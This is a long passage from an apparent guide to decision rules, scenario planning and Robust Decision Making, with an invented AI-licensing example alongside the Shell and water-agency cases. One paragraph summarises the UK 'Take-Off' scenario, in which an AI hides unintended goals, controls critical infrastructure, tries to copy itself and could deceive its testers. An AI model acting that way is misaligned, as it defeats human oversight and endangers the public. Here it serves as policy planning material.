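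The same objection applies to the licensing decision. An analyst might add a one-in-a-million scenario in which spies steal model designs from the licensing office and cause a disaster. License would score 0 in that scenario, and the other options would score 50. A government using maximin would then switch from License to Build capacity, whose worst score is still 30. If it weighted the scenarios by probability instead, the new one would make almost no difference.

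Harsanyi was criticizing the American philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to work out what principles of justice people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls did not recommend the rule for everyday choices. As Sunstein explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he thought it reasonable in special circumstances, above all when three conditions hold together:

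- people cannot assign probabilities, or are extremely unsure of them;
- they care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options they reject could have results that they could hardly accept.

Sunstein also describes how the philosopher Stephen Gardiner extended this defense of maximin to precautions against environmental and other threats. In Gardiner's example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who had no idea of the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which would exclude the spies. This limit is sensible, but people need at least a rough idea of how likely a threat is to apply it, so defenders of maximin can't avoid probabilities entirely.

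The government's table doesn't clearly meet Rawls's conditions. Waiting could be disastrous, but licensing guarantees only 45, and most ministers would care about the difference between 45 and 95. If they didn't, they could count every score above 45 as 45. The equal-weight averages would then be 35 for Wait, 45 for License now and 41.25 for Build capacity, so licensing would rank first under Laplace's rule as well as under maximin. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin leads to reasonable choices only where expected value would lead to much the same ones.

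The case for maximin is stronger when a loss would be irreversible. A government that sets hundreds of safety rules can accept some failures because its successes make up for them over time, but nothing can make up for a disaster after which it can make no more decisions. Expected value reflects this only if the disaster's score is low enough, and a scale that stops at 0 may understate how much worse the disaster is than an ordinary failure.

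Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm and know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. He recommends special precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic. The first recommendation favors Build capacity, which would let the government license later, and the second favors License now. If a catastrophe might come too quickly for the government to respond, keeping an option open is not enough.

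Licensing can itself do permanent harm, for example if developers move abroad and never return. Sunstein warns that avoiding the worst case may also mean giving up very large benefits or creating new risks. He argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. The rule becomes attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable, but then ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the same precautions.

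### When the rules agree

If one option is best in every scenario, the choice of rule hardly matters, because no rule ranks another option above it. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they know nothing about the probabilities within that range.

An option that is nearly best everywhere is almost as easy to choose. If its largest regret is five points, no other option can beat it by more than that in any scenario. No other option can then be more than five points ahead on average score, worst score or Hurwicz score, even if the average uses unequal probabilities. A government that doesn't trust the regret rule still has a good reason to calculate regrets, because the largest regret limits how much it can lose by choosing the wrong rule.

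In the licensing example, even the option with the smallest maximum regret has a maximum regret of 35, which is too large to ignore. If a government chose by majority among Laplace, maximin and minimax regret, the result could depend on which options were listed. With the original options, two of the three rules would rank Build capacity above each alternative. If someone then proposed the state takeover, minimax regret would rank License now above Build capacity, and License now would win. In other tables, a majority of the rules can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

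### What to do when they disagree

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible reasons for focusing on the worst case, as some ministers do. People may be unable to assign precise probabilities and decide to act as if the odds were unfavorable. Or they may think bad outcomes deserve extra weight, even when they know the odds.

One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the minister would still reject waiting if each scenario had a known chance of exactly 25 percent. If the minister would then accept waiting, better evidence about AI progress could settle the matter. If the minister would still reject it, no forecast of those odds will help, because the objection is to the size of the possible loss.

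The government can then adjust the scores to reflect that objection. If it lowers Wait's score in Accelerate from 5 to −50, Wait's equal-weight average falls to 46.25 and Build capacity comes first. If the government also decides that Build capacity would leave the country dangerously exposed in Accelerate, and cuts that score from 30 to 10, License now comes first. Ministers may disagree about these numbers, but they will at least be arguing about how bad a disaster would be instead of whether to use maximin or Laplace.

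Finding a better option may settle the disagreement sooner. The government could build capacity and also pass a standby licensing law that it can bring into force within weeks. Suppose this combination scores 70 in Stall, 65 in Slow, 60 in Continue and 50 in Accelerate. Compared with Build capacity alone, it loses five points in both Stall and Slow, because the law worries investors, but gains 20 in Accelerate.

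| Option | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| License now | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Build capacity | 58.75 | 30 | 35 |
| Build capacity with a standby law | 61.25 | 50 | 25 |

The new option is best on all three measures and would pass a satisficing standard of 50 in every scenario. Under Hurwicz's rule it leads until w reaches 0.64, so only quite optimistic ministers would still wait. These results depend on whether officials could bring the law into force in time, but they can rehearse that, unlike the speed of AI progress.

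## Building a small set of scenarios and testing plans against it

If planners leave out the scenario in which a policy fails, no decision rule will reveal the failure. Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing a few scenarios, describing them in enough detail to test a plan, and getting decision makers to take them seriously, which has often been the hardest part.

### From nuclear strategy to oil

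*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the technique from American nuclear defense projects after the Second World War to corporate planning in the late 1960s. Herman Kahn, a physicist known for his work on nuclear strategy, helped bring it into business. According to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. He preferred metaphors and historical parallels to statistics. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell was an early client.

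In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined a Hudson Institute exercise that looked ahead to 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) describes the exercise's two main scenarios. One had free trade and steady growth. In the other, politics limited the oil supply, governments took control of energy markets, and the big oil companies declined.

Shell's ordinary planning system was a poor guide to that second world because it assumed business would continue much as before. It forecast one year in detail and the next five in outline. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls a Shell study from January 1971 that apparently treated $2.75 a barrel as the highest conceivable oil price by 1975. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, had privately guessed $10 to $12 for the years after 1976.

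### The two-by-two grid

The best-known way to build scenarios has four steps:

1. List the outside forces that could change the result of the decision.
2. Pick the two that matter most and are hardest to predict.
3. Give each force two contrasting outcomes.
4. Combine the outcomes into four futures, and describe how each one comes about.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early grid of this kind from Shell's French company. One uncertainty was how much natural gas would be available, since gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil. The other was whether France would keep rules that favored its national oil companies and held down Shell's market share. For Shell, the four futures meant roughly this:

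| | France keeps its rules | France opens its oil market |
|---|---|---|
| **Little gas** | Strong demand for oil, but a capped share for Shell | Strong demand, and Shell can compete for it |
| **Plenty of gas** | Weaker demand and a capped share | Weaker demand, but Shell can compete for it |

Wack found the grid of little use for making decisions, though it takes an afternoon to draw and anyone can follow it. It led only to obvious and conflicting advice, such as expanding under one scenario and holding back under another, and didn't help managers choose between them. Describing each scenario as fully as an ordinary plan would also have almost quadrupled the work.

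Another weakness of the grid is that any third force has to stay fixed or become part of one of the first two. And if the two forces tend to move together, some corners are hard to believe. For example, a grid of AI's abilities against its use would have a corner where AI can do almost everything but hardly anyone uses it.

### Shell's scenarios before the oil crisis

In 1971 Wack's team wrote four scenarios for the whole company. In one, growth continued as usual. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled their tax on oil, the world economy grew at half the usual rate, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but top managers saw nothing in them to act on. These managers regularly decided whether to risk $50 million on exploratory drilling, but they had geological theories and comparable sites to guide them. The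 scenarios only listed things that might happen.

The planners then looked for what Wack called predetermined elements, the parts of the future that past events had already settled. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect flooding within days.

To find the equivalent for oil, the team studied what each producing country would want. No country had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the income. Saudi Arabia could pump much more oil but would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave some in the ground. Iran could spend the money but would run down its reserves, which gave it good reason to seek higher prices. The industrial countries' need for imports was growing faster every year. Wack concluded that ordinary national interest would lead to a squeeze on supply, even if no government was hostile to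 the West.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, which Wack considered more likely, a disruption occurred in 1975. Its three scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments, or nobody solved the problem.

The second family of scenarios was meant to make managers doubt their belief that supply would keep up with demand. Wack called one of these the "three-miracles" scenario because it required three unlikely things to happen. First, explorers had to find huge reserves in every major region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 percent for each region, so the chance of success in three regions would be under 3 percent if the outcomes were independent. Second, producing countries had to pump as much as their customers wanted. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

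The presentation impressed top managers, who extended scenario planning to the larger operating companies and decided to warn governments. Yet Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on it. One problem was the number of scenarios. Wack later thought six was far too many, and in a second article he recalled calling another futurist's set of six "impenetrable". According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), Wack advised using at most four scenarios and ideally three, because managers who see only two are tempted to split the difference.

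For the 1973 set, the planners treated the disruption as certain and only its timing and size as uncertain. To estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too soon, they also added two "phantom" scenarios, which they did not believe, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. Five years was about the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and 15 the time needed to pay it off.

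### How much the scenarios helped Shell

The oil embargo began in October 1973, and prices quadrupled. Shell (2013) later credited the scenarios with gains in the billions of dollars. Checking that figure would require knowing how much Shell would have earned without the scenarios.

There is good evidence that the planners understood why a crisis was coming, but they were less accurate about its timing and size. They had expected it in 1975, and Jefferson notes that even the January 1973 scenario called "Energy Crisis" had oil rising only to $6.15 a barrel. Turnbull points out that oil companies other than Shell also warned governments of shortages.

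The evidence on whether Shell acted differently is mixed. Wack says the company gave its national businesses more freedom, since the shock would affect each country differently, and that managers prepared for slower growth in oil demand. But he also says that many were convinced only by the embargo. Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios changed Shell's operations at all, while Turnbull found evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company.

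The scenarios' influence did not always help Shell. In 1973, scenarios in which nuclear power played a larger role encouraged Shell to buy half of a reactor company, Gulf General Atomics. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built at a profit. Jefferson also says that the two most senior scenario planners took too little notice of later dangers in the Middle East. In 1976 Jefferson began to suspect that the Shah of Iran would fall, as happened in 1979, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed.

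The smaller successes are easier to believe than the claims of billions. In 1981 Jefferson used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's refining planners out of an expansion that their superiors wanted. In his experience at Shell, the scenarios mainly discouraged heavy investment based on unfounded optimism. strategy+business reports that most companies find it hard to turn their scenarios into effective decisions.

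According to Andersson, Shell also used its scenarios to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting and useful role. A ministry or an AI company could likewise write a set of futures in which its favorite policy always looks best, which is a reason to be careful with anyone's scenarios.

### Combining more than two uncertainties

Morphological analysis lets planners use more than two uncertainties. They list several factors, give each a few possible outcomes, form every combination, and discard those that make no sense. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) combined this method with expert workshops. The office wrote the scenarios quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

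They chose five factors that seemed both important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They gave each factor two plausible extremes for 2030, which makes 32 possible combinations.

The team then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other factors. Five factors make ten pairs, and each pair can combine in four ways, so there were 40 comparisons. This saved a lot of work because ruling out one pair of outcomes removed all eight combinations that contained both. The team cut the list to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

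The experts voted for five futures that differ usefully from one another, which is no reason to weight them equally by assuming that each has a 20 percent chance.

Discarding combinations that seem implausible is also risky, because people judge plausibility by what they believe today and may rule out a real possibility. In its 2026 update, the UK government generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use, but it admits that laws, costs or habits could keep use low even if AI is very capable. A careful team would record what it discarded and why, and review the list when circumstances change.

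### The five UK scenarios of 2026

In the June 2026 update, the team separated job loss from AI use, which made six factors. Two outcomes for each factor would give 64 combinations. The final five scenarios each have a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. A high score for access means many companies and countries have leading AI systems, and a high score for job loss means AI replaces many workers.

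| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Use | Job loss | Cooperation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, businesses give AI little freedom to act, and defenses mostly keep up with attacks. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI, and the criminals' attacks usually outpace the defenses.

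The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both have AI that can do most of a remote worker's job. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, employment holds up, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, firms replace many workers, and only half of those workers find new jobs.

In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029. The United States and China are racing each other, so developers neglect safety. The best system has acquired goals its makers didn't intend, hides them, and already controls critical infrastructure.

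AI keeps improving in all five scenarios. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, which is reasonable given how quickly AI has improved. The scenarios cover fast progress less well, because even Take-Off, the fastest, may be set too late if the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right.

Take-Off is also the only scenario with very fast progress, and it has the worst possible score for security. If a policy fails in that scenario, a department cannot easily tell whether the speed or the poor security caused the failure. The 2023 set included "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. A department could add a similar scenario, in which very capable AI mostly does what people intend.

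### How a department tests a policy

The UK scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and ask what would change. For each scenario, officials ask how they would meet their objectives and where, if anywhere, their plan would fail. They also ask what they would need to measure to know which scenario was happening, how people elsewhere would see each scenario, and whether their own policy would make it more likely. They then look for actions that help in several scenarios.

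The standby licensing law from the invented example shows how this works. The government would bring it into force only if danger grew. In Slow Burn, the law does little harm because the government seldom needs it. In Augmented Growth, the law can use the standards that allies already share.

In Open Frontier, many of the models come from abroad and anyone can download them, so licensing domestic developers misses much of the danger. In Transformation Economy, the government could refuse a license to one of the two dominant companies, but doing so might hurt its own economy more than the company. In Take-Off, the United States gives even close allies only limited access to its best system, months after its own government gets it. The licensing office might never see the most dangerous system, or might test it and be deceived.

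Slow Burn and Open Frontier would both belong in the payoff table's Slow column, where the law and the added capacity together scored 65. That combination might score 75 in Slow Burn and 45 in Open Frontier. Officials could then try to fix the weakness in Open Frontier, for example by extending the law to companies that use downloaded models. The Government Office for Science suggested in its first set of scenarios that effective rules for open models may need to cover any developer or user.

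The UK's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It examined what each would mean for patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, researchers and people in the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were believable.

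Leaving out the Slow Burn scenario suits a department that mainly wants to know how to use powerful AI. But testing against that scenario would reveal the danger if hospitals trained fewer doctors because they expected AI to do more of the work. Officials should keep at least one scenario in which the plan would do badly, even if they think it unlikely.

The UK guidance describes two other exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backward to the steps that could lead there. They can also add a shock, such as a safety test that does not work on very general AI systems, and check whether the plan still holds up. This helps because all five scenarios might share a mistaken assumption.

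### Whether to attach probabilities

The UK government does not assess how likely its scenarios are. Scenario planners have long disagreed about whether to estimate likelihood. EBSCO's *Scenario Planning* distinguishes an intuitive style, which offers alternative pictures of the future, from a formal one, which uses computer models to try to assign probabilities. Ivey Publishing describes an approach from Oxford in which planners consider only whether a scenario is plausible.

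The best-known dispute over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios came from climate science. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published scenarios of future emissions. It called them equally sound and gave no probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that people deciding how much to spend on preventing dangerous warming need to know how likely it is. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the odds, users with less knowledge would supply their own.

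Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat a century of population growth, politics and invention. They feared that presenting expert guesses as probabilities would hide how little anyone knew.

Schneider was right about users, because a department that plans for the middle scenario, or gives all five the same attention, has already judged how important each one is. Shell's planners made such judgments openly. Their scenarios were useful because the planners told managers which family of scenarios was most likely and why the three miracles would not happen.

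But a probability for a whole story is hard to interpret. The UK government says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will mix parts of several or move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore need not add up to 100 percent. The events of the Take-Off scenario, which include a leaked memo about an AI system trying to copy itself, will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, but the chance that AI outperforms experts at most cognitive work by 2030 may still be large.

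It makes more sense to estimate the probability of broad conditions that people can later check than to assign probabilities to detailed scenarios. Even rough ranges would help a department decide how much to spend preparing for each condition.

Another alternative, proposed by the British economist George Shackle, is to ask how surprised people would be if something happened. Several futures can all be unsurprising, so the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, and splitting one future in two doesn't force anyone to change the ratings of the others. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* reports that Shell's planners noticed the similarity to their own work in the 1980s. Surprise ratings are a good way to decide which scenarios to include, but they can't replace probabilities in calculating an expected value, so they don't help much when a government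 must weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one.

### What scenarios do to people's judgment

Details make a scenario easier to believe, though each added detail can only make it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The typical answers were 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second, although the second cannot happen without the first.

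A gripping account of Take-Off could mislead officials in the same way. To reduce this risk, planners can give every scenario about the same length and detail, and collect probability estimates before people read the stories.

Yet some planners make scenarios vivid on purpose, because people usually expect too little change. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* lists several likely causes: people start from the present and adjust too little, find unfamiliar futures hard to weigh, and are too confident in their forecasts. The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker argued in 1993 that a believable story about an unfamiliar future can counteract this overconfidence. In his experiments, people who worked through scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities.

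Later field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) complicate this. Transport professionals judged long-range investments before and after using scenarios, which did not make them consistently more or less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell with how it did in the scenario at hand, so whoever picks the scenarios can influence the decision. After seeing several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments, which is encouraging for planners who want officials to keep their options open. Neither set of experiments could show whether the choices turned out better years later.

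### RAND's crisis games

A game can test whether people know what to do in a scenario. In RAND's Infinite Potential games, players respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. The *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social disruption draws on 26 games held from April 2025 to May 2026. A game usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former officials, business leaders and AI policy specialists. RAND staff took notes in a standard format, used an AI tool to combine them, and checked the results.

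In nearly every game, players warned that AI could replace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programs could respond. They also saw that income tax would bring in less money just as more people needed help. They had no easy answer to competition with China, since adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing economic and political ground.

RAND has also reported on 26 games with five scenarios, including a cyberattack and an energy crisis, and on 17 games in Europe or with European settings. The periods overlap, so adding the numbers together could count some games twice.

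Players can discover that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that an emergency payment requires a law that doesn't exist. Such findings are valuable even from a single game, because officials can check them afterward. Agreement across many games is weaker evidence about AI, because every scenario starts with AI advancing faster than governments can manage. The games therefore can't show how likely that is, and players who spend two hours in such a crisis will naturally recommend preparing for it.

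The games also don't show that the recommended measures would work. Players propose measures without seeing how an economy would respond, and a different group might have chosen others. Even 26 games cover few of the ways a policy could go wrong. To learn which combinations of conditions make a policy fail, analysts need a computer to test it in thousands of futures.

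## Robust Decision Making, step by step

The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California tested its 2010 long-term plan in thousands of simulated futures. According to Stratus Consulting's *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* (2015), climate change endangered the plan only when combined with another problem, such as unexpectedly fast growth in demand. A planner who had tested the plan against a single hot, dry scenario might have concluded that it was safe.

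A handful of scenarios can easily miss such combinations. Ten uncertainties with three possible outcomes each make 59,049 futures, and five scenarios cover five of them. Scenarios also tie conditions together. The UK government's Take-Off scenario, for example, combines very fast AI progress with very poor security, whereas a computer can vary the two separately.

Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, does this in six steps:

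1. List the uncertainties, the policy options and the measures of success, and work out how they are connected.
2. Generate a large and varied set of futures.
3. Use a computer model to score every policy in every future.
4. Find the conditions in which the leading policy fails.
5. Redesign the policy to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
6. Compare what each version gains and gives up.

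Analysts often return to an earlier step, for instance when a failure suggests a new option. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

### Models that don't have to predict

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND over computer simulations of combat. In April 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. The voyage would take about two months, and everyone knew which forces each side had. RAND's skeptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying that their models offered insight rather than predictions, which left the skeptics wondering how useful that insight was.

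A model can help people choose without predicting what will happen. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, distinguishes two ways of using models. A consolidative model combines everything known about a system and can stand in for that system once researchers have checked the model against reality. An exploratory model shows what would follow from many different sets of assumptions, without treating any one set as the best guess. The British could have used an exploratory model to ask which mix of ships and aircraft would cope with the widest range of Argentine tactics.

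The runs of an exploratory model can show a pattern, even though no single run is a forecast. If a policy fails in nearly every run where two conditions occur together, officials know to investigate those conditions. This only helps if the model is roughly accurate about how the conditions affect the policy, so exploratory models still have to meet some standard of accuracy.

### Framing the decision

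RDM analysts often organize the first step with a framework called XLRM, which stands for uncertainties outside the decision maker's control (X), policy levers (L), relationships (R) and measures of success (M). In the mid-2000s, RAND researchers including David Groves and Robert Lempert used RDM to study the water plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. The agency treats wastewater and sells imported water to local suppliers in western San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles. It serves about 875,000 people, according to its *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019).

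RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) summarizes the study, which fits the framework like this:

| Part of the framework | In the Inland Empire study |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Future weather; the effect of climate change on imported water; how much water soaks into the ground; how much water new housing uses; whether projects finish on time; future costs |
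| Policy levers (L) | More recycling, groundwater replenishment, storage for dry years and efficient use |
| Relationships (R) | A computer model of the water entering, leaving and stored in the region |
| Measures of success (M) | The cost of supplying water and the cost of shortages |

Who fills in the table matters, because the model can't test an uncertainty that nobody listed. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes how researchers brought in water managers from outside agencies as well as Metropolitan's own staff.

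### Two hundred dry futures

In 2005 the Inland Empire agency got slightly more than half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1 percent from recycling. It planned to use 75 percent more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water over the next two decades. Managers were confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but they had not tested it against climate change.

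The researchers combined projections from 21 climate models. These suggested that winter rain and snow in the region could rise by about 10 percent by 2030 but were more likely to fall, by up to 20 percent. Climate scientists used these ranges to produce hundreds of possible sequences of monthly weather, which the team combined with different values for the other uncertainties.

Testing every combination would take too many runs. Even six uncertainties with three values each need 729. Analysts can instead use Latin hypercube sampling, a standard technique that divides the range of each uncertainty into as many slices as there are runs and samples each slice once. With 200 runs, they test 200 different values of every uncertainty.

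Early runs showed that the plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the team concentrated on 200 futures in which the climate became drier. For each one, the model calculated the total cost over 35 years. In one future, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and shortages added $1.9 billion. The team counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20 percent more than the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held.

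The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. The team had left out every future in which the plan was likely to succeed, so this doesn't mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing. The number is useful for comparing plans, but the agency also needed to know what the failures had in common.

### Finding the conditions for failure

Analysts call this search scenario discovery. They write the scenarios after testing the policy, the reverse of the usual order in scenario planning, and base them on the policy's failures. A common tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM searches for a "box", a set of simple limits such as "rainfall down by more than 10 percent", that contains many failures and few successes.

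Suppose the government from the licensing example tests its standby law in 1,000 simulated futures. The futures differ in how much warning officials get before a dangerous AI system appears, from 0 to 20 months, and in what share of the most capable models anyone can download, from 0 to 100 percent. The law fails in 200 of them. These numbers are invented too.

PRIM starts with a box containing all 1,000 futures, so 20 percent of the box fails. It then considers cutting a thin slice, here 50 futures, from each edge:

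| Slice to remove | Failures in the slice | Failure rate in the remaining 950 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Longest warning | 2 | 20.8% |
| Shortest warning | 24 | 18.5% |
| Smallest share of downloadable models | 4 | 20.6% |
| Largest share of downloadable models | 17 | 19.3% |

PRIM removes the futures with the longest warning because that cut leaves the highest failure rate. It then compares the four edges of the smaller box and cuts again. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so a poor one does little harm. After the last cut, PRIM checks whether moving any edge back out would raise the failure rate.

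Analysts judge each box along the way by two numbers:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every future | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Under 10 months' warning and over 40% downloadable | 300 | 160 | 80% | 53% |
| Under 6 months' warning and over 50% downloadable | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
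| Under 4 months' warning and over 60% downloadable | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

As the box shrinks, density rises and coverage falls. Early cuts remove mostly successes, but later cuts have to remove failures too, because the failures thin out gradually instead of stopping at a sharp edge. Density and coverage could both reach 100 percent only if a box contained every failure and no successes.

The best box depends on its purpose. Officials who want to know why the law fails might choose the one with 80 percent density, since the law fails in most of the futures inside it, but that box misses 80 of the 200 failures. Officials who want to prepare for as many failures as possible might prefer the larger box, even though the law works in almost half of the futures in it. Analysts can also set aside the futures in their chosen box and run PRIM again on the rest to look for a different kind of failure.

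Lempert adds that people must be able to understand the result. A box with seven conditions might have high coverage and density, but few ministers would remember it. Some failures also fit badly into any box. If a water plan fails whenever the loss of rain and the growth in demand together exceed a certain amount, the failures fill a triangle. Analysts can tilt the box to fit the triangle better, but then its edges no longer correspond to simple statements about rain or demand.

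In the Inland Empire study, scenario discovery found that three things generally had to happen together for the current plan to become too expensive:

- rain and snow declined a lot;
- climate change greatly reduced imported water;
- less water soaked naturally into the local groundwater basin.

This makes sense because one source of water can partly replace another. If the rain fails, for instance, the agency can import more water, unless imports are short too. Testing one threat at a time would have missed the problem.

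Analysts can also use the same technique to find conditions in which a plan succeeds. Lempert describes a test of the Sacramento region's 2016 transportation plan, which aimed to improve travel and fairness while cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. Whether the plan met all its goals depended mainly on how efficient cars became and how much economic growth and the cost of driving affected the amount people drove. A regional council can monitor these factors even though it can't control them.

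### Redesigning the plan

The researchers next compared nine plans for the Inland Empire. One kept the current plan unchanged. Four others added improvements at the start, such as faster recycling or more efficient water use, and then stayed fixed until 2040. The remaining four could change. The agency would capture more storm water and encourage people to use less if its spare supply, averaged over five years, fell below a set level.

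| Plan | Futures above the cost limit, out of 200 |
|---|---:|
| Current plan, never changed | Nearly 120 |
| Current plan, with later changes if supplies run low | About 30 |
| Current plan, with every improvement at the start | Almost none |

Allowing the current plan to change removed about three quarters of the failures without any extra projects at the start. It also did better than adding more groundwater replenishment at the start and then keeping the plan fixed.

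Making every improvement at once was the safest option. Safety normally costs extra, but the agency expected early action to save money because it believed many local sources would be cheaper than imported water in the future. The remaining drawbacks were the demands on staff time and political goodwill. The model did not count these, so RAND left managers to decide how much early action was worth those burdens.

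This makes the study a good demonstration of the method, but it also made the decision fairly easy. Governments often face the opposite situation, where the safest policy is also expensive. In the invented example, licensing is such a policy if AI progress stalls. RDM can then show how many failures each extra dollar prevents, but people still have to decide how much to spend.

### What the agency did with the results

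The project also tested how to advise managers, who saw the same planning problem analyzed in three ways. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the project's workshops, partly so that others can improve on the approach.

Ordinary scenario planning showed that the current plan would work in a wetter climate but would need more recycling and efficiency in a drier one. Adding probabilities to the scenarios gave only a 7 percent chance of a shortage, provided the agency met its recycling and replenishment goals. The managers did not trust the probabilities and soon set the estimate aside. RDM identified the threats and compared ways to deal with them.

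In a survey at the end, the managers rated RDM slightly more useful than the other methods and found ordinary scenarios easiest to understand. Stratus Consulting reports that the managers later expanded and sped up their investments in recycled water and in removing salt from groundwater. They also became more confident that they could manage the threats.

Yet the agency chose ordinary scenario planning for its future work. RDM was harder and more expensive, and managers needed a consultant to explain its charts. When the researchers widened the test to more than 2,000 combinations of conditions and actions, they no longer found the short list of threats that the agency most wanted. According to Stratus Consulting, the agency also felt that the extra analysis had not affected its final decision.

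That last reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that managers increased their investments because of RDM. Perhaps they already favored those investments and the study gave them better arguments. RAND says the agency used the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan to partner agencies and to justify going further. Richard Atwater, the agency's general manager at the time, was unsure whether support for the plan grew because of the results or because a respected organization had led the discussions.

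The Inland Empire Utilities Agency later returned to using large sets of futures. For its *Integrated Water Resources Plan* (2016), it worked with RAND again and tested its supplies under 106 climate scenarios. In these scenarios, the region warmed by 0.5 to 3.5 degrees Fahrenheit by 2040, but there was no clear trend in rain and snow. The plan's stated aim was a robust strategy that could adapt to many possible futures.

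### When measures of robustness disagree

A robust option does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, but there are many ways to measure that. The Inland Empire study counted the futures in which each plan stayed under a cost limit. Analysts call this a domain criterion, and it is a form of satisficing. Several measures applied to two options from the invented licensing example give different answers:

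| Measure | Wait | Build capacity | More robust option |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average score | 60 | 58.75 | Wait |
| Worst score | 5 | 30 | Build capacity |
| Largest regret | 60 | 35 | Build capacity |
| Standard deviation, or how widely scores vary | 35 | 17.5 | Build capacity |
| Total shortfall below the option's own median score | 80 | 40 | Build capacity |
| Share of scenarios with at least 60 points | 50% | 75% | Build capacity |
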